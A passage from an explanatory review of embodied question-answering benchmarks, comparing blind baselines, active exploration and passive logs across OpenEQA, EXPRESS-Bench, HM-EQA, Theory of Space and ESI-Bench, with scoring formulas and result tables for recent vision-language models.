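*Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) showed how much this mattered. One of its programs looks up each question in the training data and gives the most common answer, which works because all but six of the 933 test questions also appear there, asked about other houses. The program got 48.45% right without seeing anything. The best exploring agent of the time got 53.58% when it started ten steps from the object, but 44.32% when it started fifty steps away. Even a system given the last five views of the shortest route to the object scored 55.9%.

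Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, withheld one kind of input at a time from models. On an expanded version of the same questions, a model that received only the question scored 48.8%, compared with 19.8% for always giving the most common answer and 64.0% for the full model, which had views from the correct route. The agents also made little use of the question when navigating. Starting 30 actions away, the full agent stopped 4.17 m from the object on average, and an agent that never received the question stopped 4.11 m away.

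*Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019) also found that the blind program answered most accurately. It defended the exploring agents by arguing that they navigated much better, which made their answers more credible. This defence is weak because if an agent reaches the car but names its colour less accurately than a program that never moved, it is not making good use of the view.

*IQA* (Gordon, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2017) had already avoided the problem. Its agent moves around a virtual kitchen and can open fridges, cabinets and microwaves to answer questions such as whether there is lettuce in the fridge. Each of the more than 75,000 questions comes with its own arrangement of objects, and the same question has different answers in different arrangements. When Thomason and colleagues tested a model that received only the questions, it scored 41.7%, exactly chance, while a model that received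 the positions of all the objects scored 88.3%. But the more evenly a test scatters objects, the less an agent gains from knowing where people keep things, and that knowledge helps a great deal in searching a real house.

### The same questions asked two ways

By 2024, vision-language models could answer free-form questions about scenes they had never trained on. *OpenEQA* (Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaced the templates with questions written by people. Annotators watched a tour of a real home or office and wrote questions its users might ask an assistant. Two more people checked each question and discarded any that were ambiguous, unanswerable or wrongly answered, which left 1,636 questions of seven types.

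| Question type | Example | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | What is left of the kitchen pass-through? | A bicycle |
| Recognising an attribute | What colour is the kitchen backsplash? | Black |
| Recognising a state | Is the microwave door propped open? | No |
| Locating an object | Where is the checkers board? | Entryway table |
| Spatial reasoning | Can another cookie jar fit on the cookie jar shelf? | Yes |
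| Functional reasoning | Where can I store the house key? | The lockbox on the door |
| World knowledge | Does this house have forced-air heating? | No |

OpenEQA has two tracks. On the recorded-tour track, which covers all 1,636 questions, the system answers from a tour it is given, much as smart glasses might answer from what the wearer has already seen. On the exploring track, the agent starts where the tour started but has to find the evidence itself, as a household robot would. This track uses the 557 questions about homes that exist as 3D scans in a simulator, so each of these questions appears on both tracks with the same answer.

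Free-form answers are hard to mark, because "to the right of the stove" and "to the left of the fridge" may both describe where the toaster is. Majumdar and colleagues collected five acceptable answers for each question about an object's location. They had GPT-4 compare each response with the stored answers and give it a mark σ from 1 (wrong) to 5 (correct). The correctness score is the average of (σ − 1)/4, expressed as a percentage. On a sample of 300 responses, GPT-4's marks correlated with people's at 0.909, and people's marks correlated with one another at 0.91 to 0.93. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 were much less reliable markers.

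The exploring track also has an efficiency score, which multiplies each answer's mark by a measure of how direct the route was:

E = average of (σ − 1)/4 × l / max(p, l)

Here p is the number of steps the agent took and l is the number in a reference route that shows enough to answer. Suppose an answer earns a mark of 4, which is worth 0.75, and the agent took 240 steps where the reference took 60. The answer then adds 0.75 × 60/240, or about 0.19, to the total instead of 0.75. The reference is the scripted tour, which may be longer than necessary. An agent that finds a shorter route gets no extra credit, because l / max(p, l) is never more than 1, although Majumdar and colleagues say that such an agent could score above 100%.

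### What the scores compare

The table lists scores for GPT-4 without images, GPT-4 reading another model's captions of sampled frames, GPT-4V looking at up to 50 frames, and people. The second column of scores covers only the tours of simulated homes, which the exploring track uses.

| System | All recorded tours | Tours of simulated homes | Exploring the same homes | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
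| GPT-4, question only | 33.5 | 35.5 | 35.5 | not applicable |
| GPT-4 with captions | 43.6 | 40.0 | 38.1 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4V | 49.6 | 46.6 | 41.8 | 7.5 |
| People | 86.8 | 85.1 | 85.1 | not reported |

GPT-4V beat a model that saw nothing by 16 points on the recorded tours and by six on the exploring track. On questions that need spatial understanding, the systems often did no better than the blind models. The benchmark counts abstention as a wrong answer, so when a system declined to answer, Majumdar and colleagues substituted the guess of the same language model without images. Some of the GPT-4 systems that worked from written descriptions declined up to 55% of the time, so much of their score came from these guesses.

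The first results from the two tracks don't measure the active-passive gap well. This gap is the difference between a model's score on evidence it gathered and its score on evidence supplied to it, but neither GPT-4 nor GPT-4V chose where to go. A program explored each home by repeatedly heading for the edge of the area it had already seen, whatever the question was, and the models then answered from the resulting footage. In the notation used earlier, the policy π did not depend on Q. Comparing the tracks therefore means comparing a person-like tour with a longer, more exhaustive one. GPT-4V scored five points lower on the exploring track, which is about the size of the statistical error in the difference. The human score is the same on both tracks because people answered after watching the tours and did not explore.

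Later systems do use the question to choose a route. Fine-EQA, a system from 2025, first heads for unexplored areas and then searches rooms relevant to the question more closely. It scored 43.27 on the exploring track, about the same as GPT-4V, but its efficiency was 29.16, compared with 7.5 for GPT-4V. Dividing efficiency by correctness shows that GPT-4V's answers earned about 18% of the credit available for a direct route and Fine-EQA's about 67%. Better search made the routes much shorter but hardly improved the answers. Other papers, such as *Spatiotemporal Knowledge Graphs as Persistent Scene Memory for Embodied Question Answering* (2025), use only the passive half of the benchmark. *FAST-EQA* (2026) tested a newer exploring system on a subset of 184 questions from the exploring track.

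### Whether the agent saw what it describes

In *Beyond the Destination*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed Fine-EQA and a benchmark called EXPRESS-Bench, which has 2,044 questions about scanned buildings. They were concerned that agents get credit for answers they have no evidence for. For example, one question is where in the bathroom the user left a bathrobe, and the stored answer is that it's hanging on a hook on the wall. An agent that never finds the bathroom can still say "on the wall", and a grader that compares only the wording will accept it.

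The marking model in EXPRESS-Bench therefore also receives the agent's final view. It gives the answer a mark σ from 1 to 5 and a grounding score δ. δ is 1 if the view is relevant and the agent describes it accurately, 0.5 if the view is relevant but the description is wrong, and 0 if the view is irrelevant, even if the answer is right. The final score is the average of σ × δ / 5.

| System | Score ignoring grounding | Score with grounding |
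|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, question only | 59.15 | not applicable |
| GPT-4o-mini, frames from the correct route | 58.37 | not applicable |
| Random exploration | 62.75 | 36.95 |
| Fine-EQA | 63.95 | 40.55 |
| People watching the correct route | 83.99 | not applicable |

Fine-EQA's score falls by more than a third when grounding is included. The first column overstates the blind model's performance because even a completely wrong answer scores 1/5, or 20%. On OpenEQA's scale, where a wrong answer scores zero, DeepSeek-V3's 59.15 would be about 49.

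The agents also seem to have found little. The shortest route from the start to the target averaged 6.6 m, and Fine-EQA finished an average of 6.43 m from the target. An agent can sometimes see the answer from across a room, but on average Fine-EQA ended up about as far away as it had started. Random exploration came within four points of Fine-EQA on the grounded score.

The grounding check uses only the final view, so an agent that counts two chairs in the kitchen and then one more in the study could give the right total and still get no credit for grounding. Jiang and colleagues avoid most such cases by generating each question from a single view at the end of a route. EXPRESS-Bench therefore mainly tests whether an agent can reach the right place, and requires little combining of views into a layout.

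Jiang and colleagues also judged 62.3% of OpenEQA's questions to be ambiguous, compared with 9.7% of those in their own benchmark. An agent exploring a home with three bathrooms may not know which one a question refers to, even if the question is clear to someone who has just watched a tour of one bathroom. However, Jiang and colleagues were judging a rival to their own benchmark, and OpenEQA's checkers had already removed the questions they found ambiguous.

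### Deciding when to stop

An agent that stops exploring too early has to guess the answer, but exploring everything wastes steps. In *Explore until Confident*, Ren, Clark and colleagues (2024) used a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when the agent should stop. They tested it on HM-EQA, their set of 500 multiple-choice questions about 267 scanned buildings. The agent's step limit is three times the square root of the floor area in square metres, or 30 steps for 100 m².

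At each stop, the robot asks a vision-language model two things about the current view. The model gives a probability f to each of the four options, and it gives the probability that the view is good enough to answer from, which is the relevance Rel. The robot combines them into a score for each option:

ρ = Rel × (f − 1)

The score is always between −1 and 0. If the view is irrelevant, Rel is close to 0, and so is every option's score. If the view is relevant, an option the model thinks unlikely gets a score well below 0. (Ren and colleagues describe the score as high when the view is relevant and the model confident, but by their formula an irrelevant view also produces a high score, which is what the method needs.)

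To decide how low a score must be to rule out an option, Ren and colleagues ran the robot through 300 practice questions with known answers. For each question, they recorded the lowest score the correct answer received during the run. They then chose a threshold that the correct answer had stayed at or above in the desired share of runs. If the user accepts an error rate ε of 20%, that means at least ⌈301 × 0.8⌉ = 241 of the 300 runs.

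Suppose this gives a threshold of −0.6, and the robot has to say where a black suitcase is. The probabilities below are invented.

| View | Relevance | Bedroom | Hallway | Storage room | Living room | Options left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0.1 | f = 0.70, ρ = −0.03 | f = 0.10, ρ = −0.09 | f = 0.10, ρ = −0.09 | f = 0.10, ρ = −0.09 | All four |
| Dim doorway | 0.7 | f = 0.40, ρ = −0.42 | f = 0.45, ρ = −0.39 | f = 0.10, ρ = −0.63 | f = 0.05, ρ = −0.67 | Bedroom, hallway |
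| Dark shape by the coats | 0.9 | f = 0.20, ρ = −0.72 | f = 0.70, ρ = −0.27 | f = 0.05, ρ = −0.86 | f = 0.05, ρ = −0.86 | Hallway |

The model scores the bedroom much higher than the other options while the robot faces the wall, but this has no effect because the view is irrelevant. If an option's score falls below the threshold at any view, the robot rules it out for the rest of the run. When only the hallway is left, the robot stops and gives that answer. If it runs out of steps with several options left, or has ruled them all out, it gives the answer the model scored highest at the most relevant view.

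The method guarantees that the correct option survives in at least 80% of new runs, if the new questions and buildings resemble the practice ones. This guarantee covers all runs together, including those that end with several options left, where the correct one is more likely to survive. Runs that end with a single option could therefore be wrong more than 20% of the time. Ren and colleagues, however, take the guarantee to mean that a robot can be 80% confident in its answer when only one option is left.

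In simulation, the robot needed about 71% of its step budget to reach 58% accuracy. A robot that stopped when relevance alone passed a fixed threshold needed 85%. Ren and colleagues also tried stopping the robot when the model's answer probabilities were concentrated on one option. It stopped too early, because the model often gave one option a high probability while the robot was facing an empty wall.

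Even with the full budget, accuracy was only about 60%. Ren and colleagues attribute this largely to the model giving wrong answers when the relevant object was in view. Training the model specifically to answer questions, using 300 of them, raised its accuracy on the remaining 200 from 56.2% to 68.1%, which supports their explanation.

Later work has extended this approach. *EfficientEQA* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines efficient exploration with free-form answers. *CommCP* (2026) uses a similar stopping check for several robots that share what they find. It multiplies an option's probability by the relevance of the view and accepts the option when the product passes a user-set threshold.

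### Search, reasoning and luck

E3VS-Bench, from 2026, asks questions that depend on viewpoint, so the agent must look at the right object from a position that shows the answer. S3-Bench, from the same year, combines exploration with streaming questions. In a comparison of active tests, Liu and colleagues list E3VS-Bench as checking, at least partly, that the starting view isn't enough to answer the question. They list it as having a random baseline but no oracle route or test of abstention. They list EXPRESS-Bench as having no random baseline, although Jiang and colleagues report one in which the agent moves at random and GPT-4o-mini decides when to stop.

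When an agent explores to answer one question, a wrong answer may come from poor search or poor reasoning, as with the mug. A correct answer is also ambiguous, because the agent may have come across the object by turning a corner at random. Fine-EQA's small lead over random exploration suggests that much of the credit on EXPRESS-Bench comes from this kind of luck.

Some researchers also object that giving an agent a question before it explores narrows what it learns. *EXCALIBUR* (2023) lets agents explore a home for a long time before asking them anything, to avoid "myopia induced by goal conditioning". An agent looking for the car can ignore the upstairs and still score full marks, so its score shows little about whether it understands the house. *Theory of Space* also has models explore without a question.

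One defense of giving the question in advance is that real tasks come with goals. Ren and colleagues give the example of a household robot that has to check whether the stove is off. Its owner wouldn't want it to survey the bedrooms first. *BridgeEQA* (2025) takes its questions from bridge inspection, where the purpose of the visit determines what an inspector needs to see. In such tasks, ignoring irrelevant areas is a skill, and a benchmark that gives the question in advance tests it directly.

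This reply answers the complaint about narrowness but doesn't solve the problem of telling search from reasoning. Jiang and colleagues' grounding score helps a little, since it shows whether the final view was relevant. But measuring how much each failure lowers performance requires controls like the random walk and ideal route that Liu and colleagues use.

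## Exploring without a question in hand: Theory of Space

In *Theory of Space*, the model gets its questions only after it has finished exploring, so it can't tell in advance which objects will matter and has to learn where all of them are. Zhang and colleagues released the benchmark in February 2026 and presented it that year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with the same headline scores. They modelled the name on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. They use "spatial belief" to mean a model's working picture of a layout, including the parts it can't currently see.

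### Three rooms and twelve objects

A program generates three connected rooms, each a six-by-six grid, and puts four household objects in each room. Every object sits on a whole square, and no kind of object appears twice, so "the lamp" always refers to a single object. The model starts in a random place. Its instructions give the number of rooms and the names of all 12 objects, so it can tell when it has not found them all.

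The model can go to any object in view, turn by 90°, 180° or 270°, observe a 90° field of view, or stop. It can also ask for the exact coordinates of a visible object, which counts twice as much as observing. The models hardly ever did this, so Zhang and colleagues simply count steps, with a limit of 20.

Each layout exists in two versions. In the text world, an observation is a phrase such as "chair is front-left and near". "Front-left" means between 22.5° and 45° to the left of straight ahead, "near" means up to two squares away, and "mid" means more than two and up to four. In the image world, the model gets a rendered picture, along with reference pictures that show what known distances look like and which side of each object is its front. Because the rooms are identical, a model that does well in text and badly with images has trouble extracting the relations from the pictures.

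Five of the nine question types concern routes and are mostly egocentric. The other four concern survey knowledge, the map-like understanding that Chrastil and Warren tested by having people take shortcuts.

| Question type | Kind | What the model has to give |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Route | Where one object lies from another on a map, such as "north-west, near" |
| Perspective taking | Route | Where an object would appear to someone standing at a second object and facing the way it faces |
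| Perspective decision | Route | Which object someone is standing at, given what they see |
| Action to view | Route | Where an object would appear after a stated series of moves |
| View to action | Route | A series of moves that ends in a stated view |
| Mapping | Survey | Coordinates for a list of objects, with the starting point as (0, 0) |
| Mental rotation | Survey | The order in which objects would pass straight ahead during a full turn, if the walls were gone |
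| Location to view | Survey | Where an object would appear from stated coordinates and a stated heading |
| View to location | Survey | The coordinates from which a stated view is possible |

Models write their own answers instead of choosing from options. Answers that give a direction and a distance earn half a mark for each, and answers that give coordinates earn partial credit if they are close. With 100 layouts and three questions of each type per layout, a model answers 2,700 questions in each setting.

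### Measuring what each look adds

In the text world, Zhang and colleagues can calculate how much a model's observations have narrowed down the layout, regardless of what the model infers from them. Suppose the model is at (0, 0) facing north and reads that the chair is "front-left" and "mid". The chair can only be at (−1, 2), (−2, 2) or (−2, 3). If the model then goes to a lamp it knows is at (−2, 0), faces north again and reads that the chair is "front" and "near", only (−2, 2) remains possible.

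A program keeps such a list of possible squares for every object. When an observation relates two objects, it strikes out any square for one that fits none of the squares still possible for the other, and it repeats this until nothing changes. The information gain is then

E = 1 − (Σ log₂ max(1, Cᵢ)) / (N log₂ M)

where N is the number of objects, M is the number of squares each could have occupied at the start, and Cᵢ is the number still possible for object i. E is 0 when the model has learned nothing and 1 when only one square remains for each object. The logarithm makes every halving count the same, so going from 36 squares to 18 is worth as much as going from four to two.

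Suppose two objects could each be on any of 36 squares, and the model has narrowed one to four squares and learned nothing about the other. The sum is log₂ 4 + log₂ 36 ≈ 2 + 5.17 = 7.17, and the denominator is 2 × 5.17 = 10.34. E is 1 − 7.17/10.34, or about 0.31.

The benchmark itself starts from a map of 20 by 20 squares, so M is 400. At that scale, learning only which room each object is in already gives 1 − 5.17/8.64 ≈ 0.40. A model can therefore earn a good deal of credit by looking briefly into each room, and it earns the rest more slowly. GPT-5.2's curve has this shape, rising fastest at the beginning, then flattening and ending below those of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

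### Exploring compared with reading a script's log

Two scripts provide the passive comparison. SCOUT turns a full circle where it starts, goes through a door, turns a full circle in the next room, and continues until it has looked round every room. STRATEGIST begins the same way, but then repeatedly picks the object that could still be in the most squares and moves to wherever will best narrow down its position. In the passive setting, a model reads the log of a script's exploration and answers the same questions. The scripts don't have the layout in advance either, so their logs show what a fixed rule can achieve from the model's own starting position.

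The table gives average scores for the five models that Zhang and colleagues tested in both the text and image worlds. The logs come from STRATEGIST in the text world and SCOUT in the image world. Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.6V are open models.

| | Images: script's log | Images: exploring | Steps | Text: script's log | Text: exploring | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 46.0 | 17.2 | 90.4 | 72.0 | 11.4 |
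| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.5 | 57.3 | 13.6 | 86.5 | 81.5 | 13.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.1 | 29.6 | 19.6 | 73.6 | 65.9 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 24.9 | 21.3 | 16.3 | 45.6 | 36.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.6V | 16.7 | 14.4 | 15.0 | 23.4 | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| People | not reported | 96.4 | 9.8 | not reported | 86.7 | 10.8 |

Every model did worse on evidence it had gathered itself. The models also mostly needed 14 or more steps to gather it, compared with about nine for SCOUT. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the text world, which averaged 11.4 steps because it often stopped too early.

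The active-passive gap varies a great deal. The Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work calls the drop dramatic, which is fair for GPT-5.2 and Claude but not for Gemini, whose 3.2-point gap with images may be partly due to chance. GPT-5.2's 18.4-point gap in the text world also depends on which script produced the logs it was given. When Zhang and colleagues gave it SCOUT's shorter logs instead of STRATEGIST's, it scored 83.9, 11.9 points above its score when it explored for itself. So about a third of the gap reflects how thorough STRATEGIST is, and the rest is how far GPT-5.2 falls short of a script that just looks round each room in turn. For Gemini, the choice of script made almost no difference.

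With images, GPT-5.2's mapping score fell from 64.8 when it used the script's log to 43.4 when it explored for itself, and its mental rotation score fell from 83.3 to 59.7. Both question types require the positions of several objects at once, so missing even one object lowers the score. On perspective taking, GPT-5.2 and Gemini both scored between 35 and 37 whether they explored or used the log. Better exploration wouldn't help much there, because the answer depends on which way an object faces, and the models could seldom tell that from an image.

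Zhang and colleagues examined the models' routes to see what had gone wrong. GPT-5.2 tended to head for a new door as soon as it saw one, leaving the current room half explored. Gemini usually turned to scan its surroundings before moving on, much as SCOUT does. They found no clear pattern in Claude's routes.

They also varied the number of rooms and concluded that the gap widens as the space grows, which holds in three of their four comparisons. Going from two rooms to four, GPT-5.2's gap grew from 14.5 to 20.5 points in text and from 7.8 to 12.3 with images. Gemini's grew from 0.5 to 4.7 points with images but shrank from 6.1 to 3.5 in text.

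The gap may reflect the order of the logs as well as missing evidence. SCOUT finishes one room before starting the next, and its log may be easier to reason over than one that jumps between doors, even if both show the same 12 objects. The comparison also doesn't show whether the models explored any better than chance, which would require a random-walk baseline like the one Liu and colleagues use with newer models. The main result of ESI-Bench, another active benchmark from 2026, seems at first to contradict this one.

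The human scores are only a rough guide, because just three people took the test, on five layouts in each world. They scored higher with images than with text, perhaps because images show distance more precisely than words like "near" and "mid". Every model scored higher with text. When people could use instruments such as protractors and compasses, they scored 99.0 in both worlds. All the published human scores come from active exploration, so the models' active-passive gap can't be compared with a human one.

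### Asking the model for its map

A low score doesn't show whether the model misread a picture, forgot what it had seen or reasoned badly from a correct layout. To find out, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini write out a cognitive map after every step. It consists of a global map, with coordinates and a facing direction for each object seen so far, and a local map of the current view.

They scored the positions on the global map as

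(K / N) × e^(−RMSE / L)

where K is the number of objects on the map, N is the number in the scene, RMSE is the root mean square error of the positions, and L is the root mean square distance of the objects from the origin. If a model maps nine of the 12 objects with an error of two squares in a scene where L is eight, it scores 0.75 × e^(−0.25), or about 0.58.

| Measure | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text |
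|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of objects seen for the first time | 72.4 | 68.5 | 86.8 | 88.2 |
| Position on the final map | 42.0 | 62.5 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| Facing direction of objects seen for the first time | 33.5 | 43.8 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Facing direction on the final map | 20.2 | 32.2 | 91.0 | 92.5 |
| Positions that got no worse at the next step | 56.4 | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.7 |

With images, the models often misjudged which way objects faced from the start. GPT-5.2's final maps gave the correct direction 20.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four directions. The models tracked their own heading well, so losing their own orientation does not explain the errors.

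Positions started out much better and then deteriorated. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models often overwrote correct facts with wrong ones. The last row of the table is the most direct evidence for this, though it counts any worsening, even a slip of one square. The fall in GPT-5.2's position score from 72.4 to 42.0 is weaker evidence, because the first score covers only objects in view, while the second also drops for every object the model never found. Since GPT-5.2 was the model that left rooms half explored, some of that fall must be due to poor search rather than forgetting.

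When the researchers supplied the true map, GPT-5.2 and Gemini answered about 95% of the questions correctly in both worlds. They could do the geometry when given the right coordinates, but they failed to build the layout themselves. On MindCube, a correct map had done little to help the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

A written map is an imperfect measure of what a model has worked out about a layout. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to write their maps before answering, scores fell slightly. The researchers infer that the models represent more of the layout internally than they write down. Alternatively, the models may not rely on one overall map at all. Their earlier observations are still in the context, so a model asked where the lamp is relative to the chair could use the one view that showed both.

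Still, better maps went with better answers. The correlation was 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.65 for Gemini with images, and 0.42 and 0.47 in text. Squaring these figures shows that roughly a third to two-fifths of the variation in answers goes along with variation in the maps with images, and about a fifth in text. The maps are therefore useful for locating errors, but a model can have a poor map and still answer well.

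To test whether the models could tell where they hadn't looked, the researchers showed each one an empty floor plan with marked points and asked which points it had not yet observed. In the image world, Gemini scored 70.2 and GPT-5.2 scored 53.7 on a measure that penalises both missed points and false alarms. Gemini also explored more methodically and had the smaller active-passive gap. With two models, that may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if recognising unseen areas is part of deciding where to go.

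### Moving the furniture

Zhang and colleagues tested how models cope when their map of a space goes out of date by adapting the false-belief task from developmental psychology. In the original task, someone moves an object while a character is out of the room, and a child has to say where the character will look for it. Here the model is in the character's position. After it has explored, the program secretly moves or turns four of the 12 objects. The model still has the record of its first exploration, and it has to explore again and report what has changed.

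| Measure | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for identifying moved objects | 68.0 | 82.5 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| Score for identifying turned objects | 14.3 | 23.9 | 97.9 | 98.7 |
| Steps taken | 13.1 | 10.3 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Steps taken after seeing the last changed object | 6.2 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Pull towards old positions | 34.7 | 14.4 | 12.5 | 5.7 |
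| Turned objects that keep their old facing direction on the map | 68.9% | 51.1% | 5.5% | 7.9% |

In the text world, the models found nearly every change and stopped exploring almost immediately afterward. With images, GPT-5.2 spent almost half of its steps exploring after the last changed object had come into view, and it still missed most of the objects that had been rotated.

Zhang and colleagues call the failure to replace an outdated estimate belief inertia, and they measure it separately for position and for facing direction. For position, imagine two arrows that both start where the object now really is. One points to where the model originally put the object, and the other to where the model puts it now. The inertia score is

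s = cos θ × e^(−d² / 2σ²)

where θ is the angle between the arrows, d is the distance between the model's two estimates, and σ is its typical error on objects that nobody moved. Suppose a lamp moves from (0, 0) to (4, 0), the model had originally placed it correctly, and σ is two squares. If the model now puts the lamp at (1, 0), the arrows point the same way and d is 1, so s is about 0.88. If it puts the lamp at (4, 1), the arrows are at right angles and s is 0, because the remaining error has nothing to do with the old position. Errors in random directions would average out to zero, so GPT-5.2's 34.7% with images does indicate a pull towards the old position.

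The measure for facing direction is cruder, since it is the share of turned objects to which the model gives the same direction as before. GPT-5.2's 68.9% is far above the 25% that random guesses would produce, but a model could reach it without relying on its earlier beliefs. GPT-5.2 read the direction of newly seen objects correctly only a third of the time, and a model that can't tell which way a chair faces may write "north" on both visits out of habit. Showing the changed rooms to a model with no record of the first visit would separate the two explanations, because that model could still give the old direction out of habit but not out of inertia. Without that comparison, the position scores are the better evidence of inertia, and they suggest a milder problem.

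*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) reports a related failure. It tracks embodied agents' beliefs before an action, immediately after it, and again once they have seen its result. The agents formed a strong, wrong expectation as soon as they acted, revised it only slightly after seeing the result, and chose their next action based on it. Their outdated belief came from their own prediction moments earlier, whereas in the false-belief test it comes from an earlier visit.

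### What newer models keep and forget

The scores above are for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 models that their developers have since replaced. *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (La Malfa, Alon and colleagues, 2026) builds on the Theory of Space framework to test Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and eight open models. The agent explores a simulated home, office, clinic or school of four to six rooms during an evacuation alarm, then names the safest room for people to gather in. It has a goal from the start, but it still needs to see most of the building to choose well.

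Asking the models for a full map every ten steps let the researchers distinguish objects a model never wrote down from objects it wrote down and later dropped. Theory of Space's final-map score combines both kinds of error. An object counted as correct if the map had it in the right room, even if it was in the wrong square.

| | Rooms entered | Seen objects on the final map | Correct entries kept to the end |
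|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 88% | 97% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 93% | 59% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 95% | 43% | 76% |

Gemini 4 Argon lost almost none of its correct entries. Claude Sonnet 5.5 lost about a quarter of them, but it lost more earlier by recording only 55% of the objects it saw. GPT-6 Sol recorded about 69% (the second column divided by the third), so it too lost more by failing to record objects than by dropping them. All three models kept fewer of their entries in larger buildings. The comparison probably understates their ability, since La Malfa and colleagues turned reasoning off for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and set it to low for Gemini to save money.

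Stopping too early lowered GPT-5.2's score in Theory of Space. Newer models also stopped too early, and did so more often in a second version of the test, where a program stored the map and showed it to the model at every step. With the stored map, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 stopped with rooms unvisited and steps remaining in 74% of runs, compared with 10% and 21% when they had to remember the building themselves. Gemini 4 Argon did so in 6% of runs with the stored map and never without it.

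## Acting to reveal what is hidden: ESI-Bench

Models score higher when they explore on ESI-Bench, but not in *Theory of Space*, because the two benchmarks give passive models different inputs. In *Theory of Space*, the passive model gets the log of a script that explores methodically. On ESI-Bench, it gets either a single starting view, which the designers usually picked because it is misleading, or 30 views from a random path.

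*ESI-Bench* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) has 3,081 tasks of 29 types, in ten categories, set in simulated homes, offices and other buildings. The simulator includes weight, friction, liquids and mirrors, so a model can handle objects as well as look at them. At each step the model sees the view from its current position and picks one action. It can move in six directions (including up and down), turn or tilt its camera, pick something up, put it in or on something else, fill a container with water, or pour. It has 30 steps and finishes by giving an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1.

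Handling objects matters because some facts can't be seen from any viewpoint. In one type of task, an object lies on the floor beside a ramp, and the model has to say whether it would stay put if placed on the ramp. The program picks an angle between 10° and 45° and a friction coefficient between 0.3 and 3. A flat-bottomed object slides when the tangent of the angle is greater than the coefficient. At 30° the tangent is 0.58, so the object slides if the coefficient is 0.5 and stays if it is 0.7. The two ramps can look identical, so the sure way to find out is to put the object on the ramp.

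### Is the chestnut in the glass?

In another item, the model has to say whether a chestnut is inside a glass. The camera starts in line with both, so the chestnut shows through the glass and seems to be in it. From this view, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 both wrongly answered yes.

When models could act, they found four ways to check whether the chestnut was in the glass. They moved behind the glass, where nothing would block the view of a chestnut on that side. They looked straight down from above to see whether the chestnut was within the rim. They also tried picking up and pouring, since a chestnut outside the glass won't fall out of it. On all items of this type, GPT-5 scored 30.3% from the starting view and 66.1% when it explored. Guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%, so a model that takes the starting view at face value does worse than it would with no evidence.

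Hong and colleagues describe these strategies as emerging spontaneously. That is fair in that their prompt gives no instructions for settling a question, but it does list picking up and pouring among the available actions. *EviSeek* (2026), a later system that uses ESI-Bench as its main test, describes running the benchmark's exploration loop "with task-specific exploration advice", so later scores may partly reflect such advice.

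### Four ways to supply the evidence

Each question comes in four conditions, which differ in who chose the evidence:

- The starting view alone.
- Random views, which are 30 pictures along a random path from the starting position, matching the step budget.
- The model's own exploration.
- An oracle route, which here means the pictures taken along a stored, correct sequence of actions, including any handling of objects.

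The difference between a model's score when it explores on its own and its score on the oracle route is an estimate of how much poor choices of action lower its score. Errors that remain on the oracle route suggest problems with perception or reasoning. Liu and colleagues make a similar comparison with random walks and oracle routes in scans of real places.

The table shows Gemini 3.1's percentage scores for each category, with every task type in a category weighted equally. It also shows a blind baseline and the scores of people who explored with the same controls and step budget.

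| Kind of task | Question only | Starting view | Random views | Own exploration | Oracle route | People exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous views (cupboard or piano?) | 26 | 38 | 37 | 64 | 89 | 85 |
| Containers and coverings | 32 | 51 | 50 | 64 | 88 | 86 |
| Slopes and stacks | 49 | 52 | 49 | 81 | 86 | 84 |
| Mirrors | 47 | 47 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 90 |
| Arrangement of objects | 31 | 45 | 41 | 55 | 66 | 79 |
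| Size and distance | 49 | 48 | 46 | 64 | 81 | 76 |
| Rooms and routes | 48 | 54 | 52 | 58 | 68 | 70 |
| Counting | 24 | 13 | 15 | 23 | 61 | 56 |
| Changes and other agents | 36 | 37 | 37 | 53 | 70 | 77 |
| Order of actions | 25 | 44 | 47 | 55 | 73 | 74 |
| Average | 37 | 43 | 42 | 57 | 73 | 78 |

Random views made almost no difference. They lowered Gemini's score on 16 of the 29 task types and raised it on nine, but they raised GPT-5's on 16 and lowered it on 11. Hong and colleagues conclude that unselected views often add noise, and cite GPT-5's fall from 53.9% to 49.1% on questions about distance. The scores imply about 150 such questions, so the fall amounts to about seven answers and could be chance. A safer conclusion is that the extra pictures did not help. They may have missed the spot that mattered, and the models may also have struggled to combine 30 pictures without knowing how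 the camera had moved between them.

Exploration did help. Gemini's average score rose by 14 points over the starting view, and its score on naming an object that looks like something else from certain angles rose from 39.9% to 68.1%. Some of that advantage comes from having more kinds of evidence, since a random path can take the camera past a covered object but can't lift the cloth. No condition tested random actions that included handling, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of choosing actions well from that of being able to touch things.

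Counting is an exception. The program hides objects behind furniture, under chairs or in boxes, and a model that counts only what it can see from the start gets 13%, worse than the blind baseline, which is given only the question. Exploring raised Gemini's score to 23%, still no better than that baseline. Hong and colleagues write that exploration beats the shortcut baselines on counting too, but in their figures it scores slightly below them.

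### How much of the failure is bad choice of action

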